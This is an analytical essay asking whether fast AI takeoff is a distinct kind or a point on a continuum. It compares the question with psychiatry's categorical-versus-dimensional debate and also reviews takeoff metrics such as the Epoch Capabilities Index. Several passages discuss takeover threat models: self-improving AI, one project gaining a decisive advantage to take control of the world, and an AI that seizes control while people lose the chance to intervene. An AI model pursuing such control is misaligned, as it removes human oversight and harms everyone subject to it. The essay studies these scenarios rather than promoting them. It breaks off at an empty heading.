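# Is fast AI takeoff a distinct kind or a point on a continuum?

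## Fast and slow takeoff, and psychiatry's dispute over categories

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and how abruptly it would begin, and they usually describe the possibilities as "fast" and "slow". These words could name two distinct kinds of event, as "solid" and "liquid" name two states of water, or they could mark the ends of a continuum, as "tall" and "short" do. Psychiatrists face the same question about their diagnoses and have statistical methods for investigating it.

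People use "fast" for two different ideas. In this section, a takeoff is fast if it is short in calendar time. It is sharp if it breaks abruptly from the earlier trend (also called "hard" or "discontinuous"), and smooth if it does not. A takeoff can easily be fast without being sharp, or the reverse. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. Most people would call that takeoff fast, even though it is smooth.

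### From Good to "foom"

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

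The forecast failed, but that doesn't affect Good's argument. His word "explosion" suggests speed, but his premises don't imply it. The speed depends on how much better each machine is than its predecessor and how long each round of improvement takes. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain levels off at twice the first, and there is no explosion. If the gains don't shrink but each round takes thirty years, there is an explosion, but a very slow one.

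Much of the later literature is an attempt to estimate those two quantities. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about them in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

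Yudkowsky's case started from what he called a protected level, a process that stays nearly fixed while its products improve. Natural selection produced brains, but brains did not redesign natural selection. People then invented writing and science using brains much like those of the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no fixed process underneath. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same exchange, Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which gives exponential growth, instead of spending it and collecting the same sum every year. He argued that when improvements feed back into the process that makes them, progress should either die out or accelerate rapidly. A gentle takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely.

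Hanson doubted that the loop was new, since people have long used tools to improve tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart's team built such tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of computer professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a community of builders and users. For one AI project to leave everybody else behind, there would have to be many deep insights about the architecture of AI that one team could find in quick succession. Twenty such insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that was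 nowhere near enough.

Hanson said that his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about locality, meaning whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world or the whole AI sector would advance more or less together. They differed less about speed. Hanson expected a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow two or three orders of magnitude faster than before. Yudkowsky had shorter periods in mind but wrote that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

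Yudkowsky came close to saying that fast takeoff is a distinct kind. He described the curve of a self-improving AI as "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". If that is right, the way self-improvement works sets the boundary, so nobody has to choose where to put it. But he argued for the threshold from analogies with evolution and human history, and in *Hard Takeoff* he said that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively. One commenter objected that the growth rate in his compound-interest equation can take any value, so that "there is no line between fast and slow". Another asked how he could call the keyhole, the range between flat and FOOM, small if he could not do the sums. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth is a different problem from predicting its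 exact path. That is a fair distinction, but he did not estimate the size of the keyhole. He also described the keyhole as the human timescale, because from our perspective an AI would be either bottlenecked or too quick to follow. On that reading, the middle of the range is special partly because it is the speed at which people live.

### Lines drawn in years and in output

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, measured from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days.

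These bands have gaps, since a takeoff of three weeks is longer than "days" but shorter than "months". The gaps don't matter for Bostrom's purpose, because he chose the bands for what people could do in the time. Over decades, governments can respond and engineers can test one system before they build the next, but over a few hours they can do neither. The boundaries therefore reflect how quickly human institutions can react, and an AI might pass from one band to the next without any change in how it improves. Measuring a takeoff's length also requires a definite start and end, and AI Impacts remarks that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are "generally ambiguous".

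The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, avoided both endpoints by defining takeoff speed in terms of world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Christiano is therefore asking whether the economy goes through an intermediate period of growth, already very fast by historical standards, before it grows even faster.

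Christiano expects that it will. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, sets out his reasoning and Yudkowsky's replies. Christiano argues that someone could probably have built a slightly worse version of any technology a little earlier, and that this version would already have been worth a great deal. Likewise, he expects an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the nuclear bomb, which had no weaker predecessor that destroyed half a city. He adds that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until very late, so economic output would show little effect even if the technology had advanced steadily. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

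Even if Christiano is right about the intermediate stage, his test draws a line through a range of cases that shade into one another. Imagine two economies that both grow at 3 percent a year for decades. One then grows at 19 percent a year for four years and the other at 18 percent, and in the fifth year both double. If the test requires the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins, the first economy's takeoff is slow, because its output grows by a factor of 2.005 over the four years. The second's is fast, because its output grows by a factor of only 1.94. No historian would treat these as different kinds of event. Christiano doesn't insist on the particular numbers either, since he adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. He wanted a prediction that two people could disagree about and later check, and a sharp line makes that easier.

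The same takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's criterion and fast by Bostrom's. Weak AI might double output over four years, after which a human-level system might become superintelligent in three days. Conversely, a takeoff can fail Christiano's test for slowness even though the technology advances slowly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, describes AI that improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that total output hardly moves until the technology is nearly transformative.

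A shared vocabulary would settle some of this, but probably not all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, found that forecasters disagree partly because they define artificial general intelligence differently. Yet people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, and the review lists the speed of takeoff among the questions on which their disagreement depends. Bostrom and Christiano each say where "fast" begins, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect a threshold, but none of them shows that fast takeoffs resemble each other, and differ from slow ones, in any way beyond the measurement used to sort them.

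### Five symptoms or four

Psychiatric diagnoses draw lines too, and a person's treatment can depend on them. The usual reference is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, in which the American Psychiatric Association lists criteria for each disorder. For major depression there are nine symptoms: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, restlessness or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death. A person qualifies with at least five of them during the same two weeks, provided that one of the five is low mood or loss of interest. (There are further conditions, for instance that the symptoms cause real distress or impairment.)

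Suppose two people both have low mood, poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating, and the second also feels worthless. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five symptoms, so only the second person gets one. Does the second person have something the first lacks, or just a little more of the same thing?

*Pothead or Pot Smoker?*, a study of cannabis dependence, lays out the two possible answers for mental disorders. On the categorical view, people with a disorder differ in quality from people without it, although severity can vary within each group. On the dimensional view, disorders vary only in degree, so people just above a diagnostic cutoff differ little from those just below it. The fourth edition of the DSM had criteria for more than 300 disorders and implied that each was a discrete category. Critics complained that the manual's authors had trouble justifying where they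 set the thresholds, and that there was too little evidence for the categories.

Clinicians can't observe depression directly, so they infer it from symptoms such as changes in sleep, appetite and mood. A property inferred in this way is called a latent variable, and the nine symptoms of depression are its indicators. They are loose evidence, because 227 combinations of them satisfy the five-symptom rule, and two people can both satisfy it while sharing only one symptom.

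Depression is a taxon if people fall into two groups at the latent level, those with it and those without, and a dimension if they differ only in how much of it they have. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, a methods paper from the learning sciences, describes a taxon as a category with distinct boundaries and adds that a construct without such boundaries needs a threshold set by convention.

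The existence of a depression taxon would not make the five-symptom rule correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to the taxon. Members have each of the nine symptoms with a probability of 70 percent, everyone else has each with a probability of 20 percent, and the symptoms occur independently within each group. The example ignores the special role of low mood and loss of interest. About one member in ten will have four symptoms or fewer and miss the diagnosis, while about one outsider in fifty will have five or more and receive it. The table gives the share of people at each symptom count who belong to the taxon.

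| Number of symptoms | Share who belong to the taxon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 6 | 92% |

In this imaginary population, the two groups are real and the line at five symptoms is in roughly the right place. Even so, the person with five symptoms may well not belong to the depressed group, and the person with four may. The difference in kind is between the groups, and the symptom count is evidence of which one a person belongs to. If depression were a dimension, there would be no group membership to infer, and the fifth symptom would raise the estimate of severity somewhat, as the fourth did.

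A chart of symptom counts would not settle the question either. In the same example, most people have one or two symptoms, and progressively fewer people have higher counts. The chart has no second peak, even though the example was constructed with two groups, so a psychiatrist who looked only at the chart would conclude that depression was a matter of degree.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl and his co-workers made the question testable by developing taxometrics, a family of statistical procedures that examine how the indicators of a condition relate to one another across many people. A hidden group can produce patterns in these relationships that a simple continuum does not. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains that if a condition is continuous, clinicians have to justify a cutoff for treatment by something outside the diagnosis.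 If the condition is categorical, a cutoff can be judged by how well it identifies the groups. The answer also affects the search for causes, since a discrete group suggests a discrete cause.

Psychiatrists still disagree about whether disorders are categories or dimensions. In *Categories or dimensions*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed taxometric studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders, and noted that researchers had still made only limited use of the method on such conditions.

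### Thousands of patients, one takeoff

This vocabulary applies fairly easily to AI, with a takeoff in place of a patient. The indicators might include how long the takeoff lasts, how quickly output doubles and how far the leading project gets ahead of the others. The latent variable is whatever makes those measurements correlate, if they do. Fast takeoff would be a taxon if takeoffs fell into two groups on that variable, and Yudkowsky's keyhole can be read as a prediction that they do, with very few cases in between. No published study appears to have tested takeoff this way.

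Meehl's procedures are hard to apply to AI takeoff because it will happen at most once. To find out whether depression is a taxon, psychiatrists can study thousands of patients, some with two symptoms, some with five and some with eight. The procedures need that spread because the patterns they look for exist only across people. A psychiatrist could not answer the question by interviewing one patient a thousand times. Observers of a takeoff may likewise collect an enormous number of measurements, but all of them will come from a single case.

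The nearest thing to a set of comparable cases is a handful of earlier transitions. Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutually improving tools that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky disputed even this short list, denying that farming and industry belonged in the same group as a self-improving AI.

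## What would make fast takeoff a kind

The statement that fast takeoff is a distinct kind of event is too vague to test. A person who believes it might mean any of these:

- Self-improvement has a threshold, and AI develops differently on either side of it.
- If many takeoffs took place, they would fall into two groups with few cases in between.
- The course of a single takeoff contains a break, where AI capability departs suddenly from its earlier trend.
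- The features people associate with fast takeoff, such as suddenness and secrecy, occur together because they share a cause.

No published work appears to separate these four claims. They are easy to confuse because all four are true in Yudkowsky's foom scenario, where a threshold in self-improvement produces a sudden break and one project surprises everybody. But evidence for one claim need not support the others, as some hypothetical cases show.

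### One claim at a time

Suppose each unit of improvement to an AI produces a fixed amount of further improvement in the next round. If that amount is less than one unit, the rounds shrink and the total levels off, but if it is more than one, the rounds grow without limit. One unit is therefore a real threshold, like the one between a nuclear chain reaction that dies out and one that runs away. Yet starting from a single unit, the first twenty rounds add up to 18.2 units if the amount is 0.99 and 22.0 if it is 1.01. If the amount varied evenly from 0.9 to 1.1 across possible takeoffs, the twenty-round totals would run from 8.8 to 57.3 without a gap. No single path would contain a break, since the amount stays fixed throughout. The arithmetic is also the same whether one project or fifty make the improvements.

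Takeoffs could fall into two groups without any threshold between them. If half of all possible takeoffs happened under a treaty limiting computing power and lasted about ten years, while the other half happened without a treaty and lasted about one year, there would be two obvious groups. But AI would improve smoothly in both, only at different rates, and the gap between them would come from politics. If the treaty didn't affect how many projects were in the lead or how much they published, the groups would differ in little besides length.

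A break in progress could occur on its own. Suppose a researcher finds an algorithm that triples the capability of every AI overnight and publishes it the same day, and progress then resumes at the old rate. Self-improvement plays no part, and no project gets ahead, because they all receive the algorithm at once. If such discoveries come in every size, from a gain of 1 percent to a gain of a thousandfold, takeoffs still don't fall into groups.

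Features can go together because they share a cause, without forming a distinct kind. If faster AI improvement gives outsiders less time to notice and puts the leading project further ahead, then speed, surprise and concentration will rise and fall together. But if the rate of improvement can take any value, takeoffs still form one continuum, from long, public and widely shared to short, secret and concentrated. Similarly, psychiatrists who think depression is a matter of degree still expect its symptoms to be correlated.

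Each claim would be false under a different condition. There is no threshold if small changes in the strength of the feedback always make only small differences to the eventual outcome. There are no groups if intermediate takeoffs are about as common as extreme ones, and there is no break if capability stays on its trend. The features share no cause if knowing how long a takeoff lasts doesn't help predict anything else about it. With only one takeoff to observe, people could directly check only for the break.

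### What counts as a kind

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided, not only where people chose to draw a line. Gold is a standard example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, all gold has the same atomic structure, which accounts for its colour and malleability. A chemist who identifies a sample as gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature.

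Few categories outside physics and chemistry have an essence, as gold does. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers have stripes, sharp teeth and a taste for meat because they inherit these traits from other tigers, but a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) considered a version of this account for mental disorders. They rejected the idea that each disorder has an essence, because disorders have many causes and unclear boundaries.

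Boyd's account is useful for testing because it is loose. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* treats it as the most generous account of kinds and applies it only to clear cases of substance addiction. If addiction fails even then, it will fail on any stricter account. The same strategy works for takeoff. If the features of the clearest fast takeoffs don't cluster as Boyd's account requires, there is no point in looking for an essence.

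Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, called a diagnosis based on symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring disorders and from health. Intermediate cases can exist if they are uncommon. Some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only part of their cells, but they are too few to threaten the category. Blood pressure, by contrast, varies continuously from healthy to dangerous, so doctors have to choose a cutoff on practical grounds. Kendell and Jablensky also accepted categories that rest on something more basic than symptoms, such as Huntington's disease, where doctors can test for the abnormal gene. For takeoff, a zone of rarity would be a shortage of cases between fast and slow takeoffs, and a threshold in self-improvement would correspond to the Huntington's gene.

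They also warned that a disorder may well not be a valid category if rival definitions of it pick out different sets of patients. Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions of fast takeoff also pick out different cases, but Bostrom's concerns AI capability and Christiano's concerns world output. They are more like a definition of depression and a definition of unemployment than two definitions of depression, so their disagreement is weak evidence that fast takeoff is not a distinct kind.

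A diagnosis that lacks a natural boundary can still be very useful. Kendell and Jablensky regarded validity as all or nothing, but they thought that usefulness, which they called utility, came in degrees and depended on the user. The concept of schizophrenia, for example, may be invaluable to psychiatrists but of little use to criminal lawyers.

De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, disagreed on that last point. In their framework, groups are category-like if the members of each group resemble one another and the groups differ in quality. They are dimension-like if members vary within each group and the groups differ only in quantity. Mixed structures are possible, and the framework provides a formal way to determine how category-like the groups are. De Boeck and his colleagues applied it to personality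 disorders, attitudes toward capital punishment and stages of children's cognitive development.

Two takeoffs that pass the same milestones in the same order, one of them ten times as quickly, differ in quantity. Suppose instead that in one takeoff AI transforms the economy before any system is able to seize control of the world, and in the other the order is reversed. That difference looks much more like one of quality, and speeding up the slower takeoff tenfold wouldn't remove it.

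The framework fits takeoff better than an all-or-nothing test does. Even Kendell and Jablensky's zone of rarity depends on intermediate cases being "uncommon", which is a matter of degree. Most people would accept two kinds if one takeoff in fifty were intermediate, but they would argue about it if one in four were. In that case, giving the proportion would describe the situation better than deciding whether there are two kinds.

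Psychologists have also disagreed about what to call categories without natural edges. Nick Haslam's "Kinds of Kinds" (2002) distinguished five possibilities, which the psychiatric article *Clusters, lines and webs* summarises. Some conditions are not kinds at all, because people differ only along several dimensions. Practical kinds have arbitrary boundaries, fuzzy kinds have no clear ones, and discrete kinds are clearly defined syndromes. Haslam reserved "natural kind" for conditions with a known biological cause, which is narrower than the usual meaning. He thought different disorders were of different types, so classifying depression would not settle how to classify schizophrenia.

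Zachar (2002), in *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, replied that he had never meant practical kinds to be one type among several. He applies his theory to all scientific categories, even gold, and argues that internal structure alone never determines what belongs to a category. He imagines Earth joining a galactic community whose currency is based on a particular isotope of gold, because what we call gold is too common. The atoms would be the same as before, but which difference between them matters would depend partly on what people want gold for.

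Zachar's point is a useful caution, but the search for natural boundaries is still worthwhile. Chemists discovered that gold has 79 protons, and no change of currency would alter that. Here, a practical kind is a grouping that people keep because it helps them make decisions, whether or not it has a natural boundary. Fast takeoff could easily be a practical kind, since governments need to know how long they would have to respond. It would also be a natural kind on Boyd's account if underlying mechanisms made its supposed features tend to occur together.

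### Five features of a hard takeoff

People who speak of a "hard takeoff" usually mean one that is short and sharp, happens within one project, comes with little warning, and gives that project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats hard and soft as "the two types of takeoff", distinguished by whether people can intervene along the way or have no chance to adjust the AI once takeoff begins. This distinction assumes that speed and the loss of control go together.

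Shortness and discontinuity don't have to go together, and neither do most of the other pairs of properties. Davidson's three-year forecast already described a smooth, short takeoff, and one could be shorter still. A comment on a 2024 forum post about the word "slow" gives an example. Suppose that AI improves steadily with the amount of computation used to train it, that the first AI able to transform the world needs 3 × 10³³ operations, and that superintelligence needs 10³⁴, about three times as many. Developers who triple their computation every year or so would get from one to the other in about a year, without any discontinuity. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gave a takeoff of less than a year a probability of about 15 percent even if progress is continuous, and one of less than five years about 60 percent. One reason was that human brains have only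 about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, so the step from an AI that can do 20 percent of human work to one that can do all of it might be small.

The reverse case, a sharp takeoff that is long, is easiest to see in a model. The blog post *Modelling Continuous Progress* adapts a growth equation from Bostrom's book, which can be written as

dI/dt = cI + s·f(I)·I²

Here I is the AI's intelligence, c is the effort people put into improving it, and s is the strength of self-improvement. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as the AI approaches the level at which it can improve itself. The parameter d controls how suddenly f rises, and if d is infinite, self-improvement switches on all at once. The sharpness of the transition can therefore vary separately from its speed.

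Suppose c = 1 and self-improvement switches on abruptly at I = 3. If capability had been doubling once a year until then, it reaches infinity in the equation about five weeks later when s is 5, and a little over two years later when s is 0.1. Self-improvement begins equally suddenly in both cases. But strength and suddenness are not fully independent, because weak self-improvement can't produce a dramatic break in this model. At the switch, the growth rate becomes sixteen times as high when s is 5 but only 30 percent higher when s is 0.1, a change observers could easily miss.

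Concentration is also distinct from speed. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines the speed of a takeoff by how quickly the intelligence of AI systems changes, and adds that either a single agent or a collection of systems could drive the change. In Hanson's forecast, for example, growth is very fast but no project pulls far ahead.

How much warning people get depends partly on where they look. Sarma and colleagues point out that capability could grow quickly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. Outsiders would then see little until a company released something, even if progress inside the laboratory had been smooth. A sharp takeoff could also come after years of warning. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks that any fast takeoff will probably start in a world "already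 far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". By then, weaker AI would already have had large strategic effects.

Drexler's scenario also raises doubt about whether "slow" and "fast" takeoff are alternatives. The same wiki page suggests that Christiano may be describing the shape of progress before AI reaches some critical level, and Yudkowsky its speed afterward. If so, a single takeoff could fit both descriptions.

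Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* shows which features Hanson, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Drexler each expect. It also covers Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who has described more than one scenario. The question marks are from the wiki.

| Theorist | Large changes in the world beforehand | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
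| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Only Yudkowsky expects every feature in the bundle. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity, and Kokotajlo's scenario has the same combination plus a decisive advantage. The wiki calls a change a discontinuity only if one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. This definition makes concentration part of sharpness, so the two seem more closely linked than they may be.

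None of these cases refutes the claim that the features belong together. On Boyd's account a kind can have exceptions, and Kendell and Jablensky allow intermediate cases if they are uncommon. The examples show that the features can separate, but not how often they would. The table doesn't show this either, because it records the opinions of five people who have spent years reading each other's work, not data on takeoffs. Davidson's 15 percent is at least a probability, but it covers only one combination and comes from one forecaster.

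### The quarrel over "slow"

The 2024 forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people use "slow" to mean smooth, while newcomers naturally take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. It argues that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, produce powerful AI sooner, because AI would start helping with AI research early and the help would accumulate, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI would contribute little until near the end. The post warns that policymakers could misread "slow", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

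Some commenters replied that arriving sooner is not the same as going faster. If one person starts driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday and another flies on Friday, the flight is faster even if the car gets there first. That seems right, and it shows that the post's argument is about when AI becomes superhuman rather than how long the takeoff lasts. A smooth takeoff could begin earlier, last longer and still finish first.

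Others thought the proposed words missed what matters. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and the first AI far beyond humans in general. They listed five other distinctions, including whether progress is jumpy, whether it is predictable and whether AI has to improve hardware as well as software. The commenter made a version of the shared-cause claim, writing that these properties are "quite correlated" because a very short takeoff leaves little time for economic effects, while a takeoff that needs new hardware takes longer and causes more of them.

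Another commenter objected to every pair of words on the list because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to name a starting point and an end point and give the time between them. Someone else was content to use "fast" and "slow" as comparative terms for takeoffs on a continuum. One participant wanted to distinguish progress driven by the wider economy from progress inside a closed group of AI systems, but suspected that the scenarios between them formed a mostly smooth continuum, perhaps with no clusters.

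The most substantial challenge came from a commenter who argued that smoothness and sharpness are too abstract, and that people should ask whether a takeoff would be concentrated in one AI, project, company or country or distributed across many. The commenter argued that when people explain why a fast takeoff would matter, they often end up talking about power, such as by predicting only a few points of leverage. The distinction between concentrated and distributed takeoffs also covers both an AI that seizes control and a person who uses AI to do so.

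The case for worrying about concentration of power rather than speed is persuasive. A three-month takeoff that left fifty countries equally powerful would be alarming for different reasons than one that left a single company in charge. But concentration also comes in degrees, since the leading project might have 20, 60 or 99 percent of the world's AI capability. Focusing on power therefore doesn't by itself make fast takeoff a distinct kind, though it might help identify one if fast takeoffs reliably concentrate power.

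### Why the features might belong together

The best argument that they do starts from the growth rate. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. The same lead could therefore mean little in a long takeoff but be decisive in a short one, even if the leader is no more secretive or ruthless. Outsiders would fall behind in the same way. During the year a government takes to pass a law, AI would become twice as capable with yearly doubling and about 4,000 times as capable with monthly doubling.

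The forum post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives several more reasons to expect concentration. If capability jumps suddenly, one project will presumably get there first. A project whose AI speeds up its own research may gain more by keeping an innovation secret than by selling it. A faster takeoff is also likely to speed up the leading edge of AI more than the rest of the economy, which makes catching up harder. Leading projects might also buy up or eliminate those behind them.

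A sharper takeoff would also give less warning. *Modelling Continuous Progress* compares a smooth and a sharp run of its model, scaled so that world output initially doubles about every 23 years. In the smooth run, output doubles in nine years, then in four, then in about one. In the sharp run, output takes 23 years to double, twice in a row, and then doubles in about a year. According to another post, *takes on takeoff*, a discontinuity would make it harder for people to coordinate or slow down, and safety methods that worked before the jump might fail after it.

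These arguments make a correlation between the features plausible, but for a kind with few intermediate cases, something would also have to push takeoffs away from the middle. One candidate is feedback from the lead itself. On Kokotajlo's account, a project innovates faster the more innovations it has access to, so its lead grows at an increasing rate. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* similarly suggests that a decisive advantage without a large lead in AI would be unstable, because the project could probably use its advantage to get such a lead soon afterwards. If that is right, moderately concentrated takeoffs would tend to become more concentrated, and the features would occur together for the sort of reason Boyd describes.

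The argument depends on the six-month lead staying at six months. If rivals also use AI to catch up, the lead may shrink as progress speeds up. If it shrinks to two weeks while capability goes from doubling every year to doubling every month, the leader's AI is still only 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* acknowledges that even in an intelligence explosion, progress could accelerate uniformly and leave nobody in front. Rivals would find it easier to keep up if imitation is easier than discovery, or if AI systems can readily trade what they have learned. High fixed costs would also weaken the link between takeoff speed and concentration. If only three companies can afford to train the best systems, AI will be concentrated in those three however slowly it improves.

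## Choosing what to measure, and on what scale

Whether takeoffs fall into distinct groups, or a single takeoff contains a break, may depend on what people measure. No published work appears to give a standard list of takeoff indicators, but existing definitions suggest five: how quickly AI capability doubles at a chosen milestone, how long AI takes to get from one milestone to another, how big the largest single step is, how far the leading project is ahead of its nearest rival, and how fast economic output grows.

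### What each indicator misses

A doubling time describes a single moment. Two takeoffs could both have AI capability doubling every six months when AI first becomes able to do half of all AI research, even if capability is soon doubling every week in one and progress stalls for lack of chips in the other. A doubling time also combines the length of a round of self-improvement with the capability gained in that round. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a one-second round that doubles an AI's capability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. He recommends separately tracking the length of a round, which he calls the generation time.

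Measuring the time between two milestones requires no scale of capability, since observers only have to recognise when an AI passes each one. But it doesn't show how AI progressed between them. If AI takes two years to go from doing 20 percent of jobs to doing all of them, it may have improved steadily, or it may have spent 23 months at 25 percent. The dates can also be unclear if a company's AI passes a milestone in private.

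One measure of sharpness is the size of the largest step, which can be expressed in years of earlier progress. If an index has been rising by 10 points a year and a new model raises it by 30, the model has brought three years of progress at once. The measure depends heavily on how companies release their models. The same year of research produces one large step if a company saves its improvements for a single launch, but twelve small steps if it releases them monthly.

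The natural unit for the leader's margin is time, as in "six months ahead", but nobody knows how many months a lead is until the rival catches up. Before then, observers can only compare the scores of systems they know about, so a project that keeps its best AI secret could appear level with its rivals.

Economic output has the best units of the five, because zero output and a doubling of output both have clear meanings. But it would show a takeoff late, because businesses take time to adopt AI and governments publish national figures only quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends. A takeoff that lasted two months could be over before the first figures appeared.

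Dollars are a ready-made scale, but anyone measuring the size of a step in AI capability has to construct one first. Two attempts to do so dominate the discussion.

### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A single benchmark distinguishes AIs only within a narrow range of ability, since weaker ones all score close to zero and stronger ones close to 100 percent. Combining benchmarks lets Epoch compare AIs released years apart.

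The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It uses the record of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the equation for a similar index of mathematical ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the probability that an AI of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises with ability. On a question with high discrimination, a slightly more able AI is much more likely to answer correctly.

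In *General capability*, a long critique of attempts to measure AI, Gregory Lewis (2026) explains that the ECI applies the same equation to whole benchmarks, with the score in place of P. If a is 1, an AI scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, 88 percent on one that is two units easier, and 27 percent on one that is a unit harder. Epoch works backwards from the scores. If a is 1 and two AIs score 88 and 27 percent on the same benchmark, their abilities must be three units apart. Epoch uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the results. Lewis wrote in August 2026 that the data covered about 50 benchmarks and 200 AIs, and that most of the AIs had taken only a minority of the benchmarks.

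The zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the units and gave the same model 150. An AI with a score of 150 is therefore not twice as capable as one with 75, and the ECI has no meaningful doubling time.

Differences between scores are supposed to mean something, but they depend on the choice of σ. With the curve above, a rise from 50 to 73.1 percent and a rise from 88.1 to 95.3 percent count as equal gains in ability. If Epoch used the cumulative curve of the normal distribution instead, the second gain would be about a fifth smaller than the first. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. The order of the AIs would barely change, and even replacing every ECI score with its rank would change little, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. But if each benchmark can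 have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the AIs, and the distances between them depend on assumptions.

Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks with current AIs in mind. He argues that if test-makers add a batch of hard coding benchmarks, "general capability" shifts towards coding, and an AI that is especially good at coding rises above the earlier trend partly because of that shift.

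### Capability in human working time

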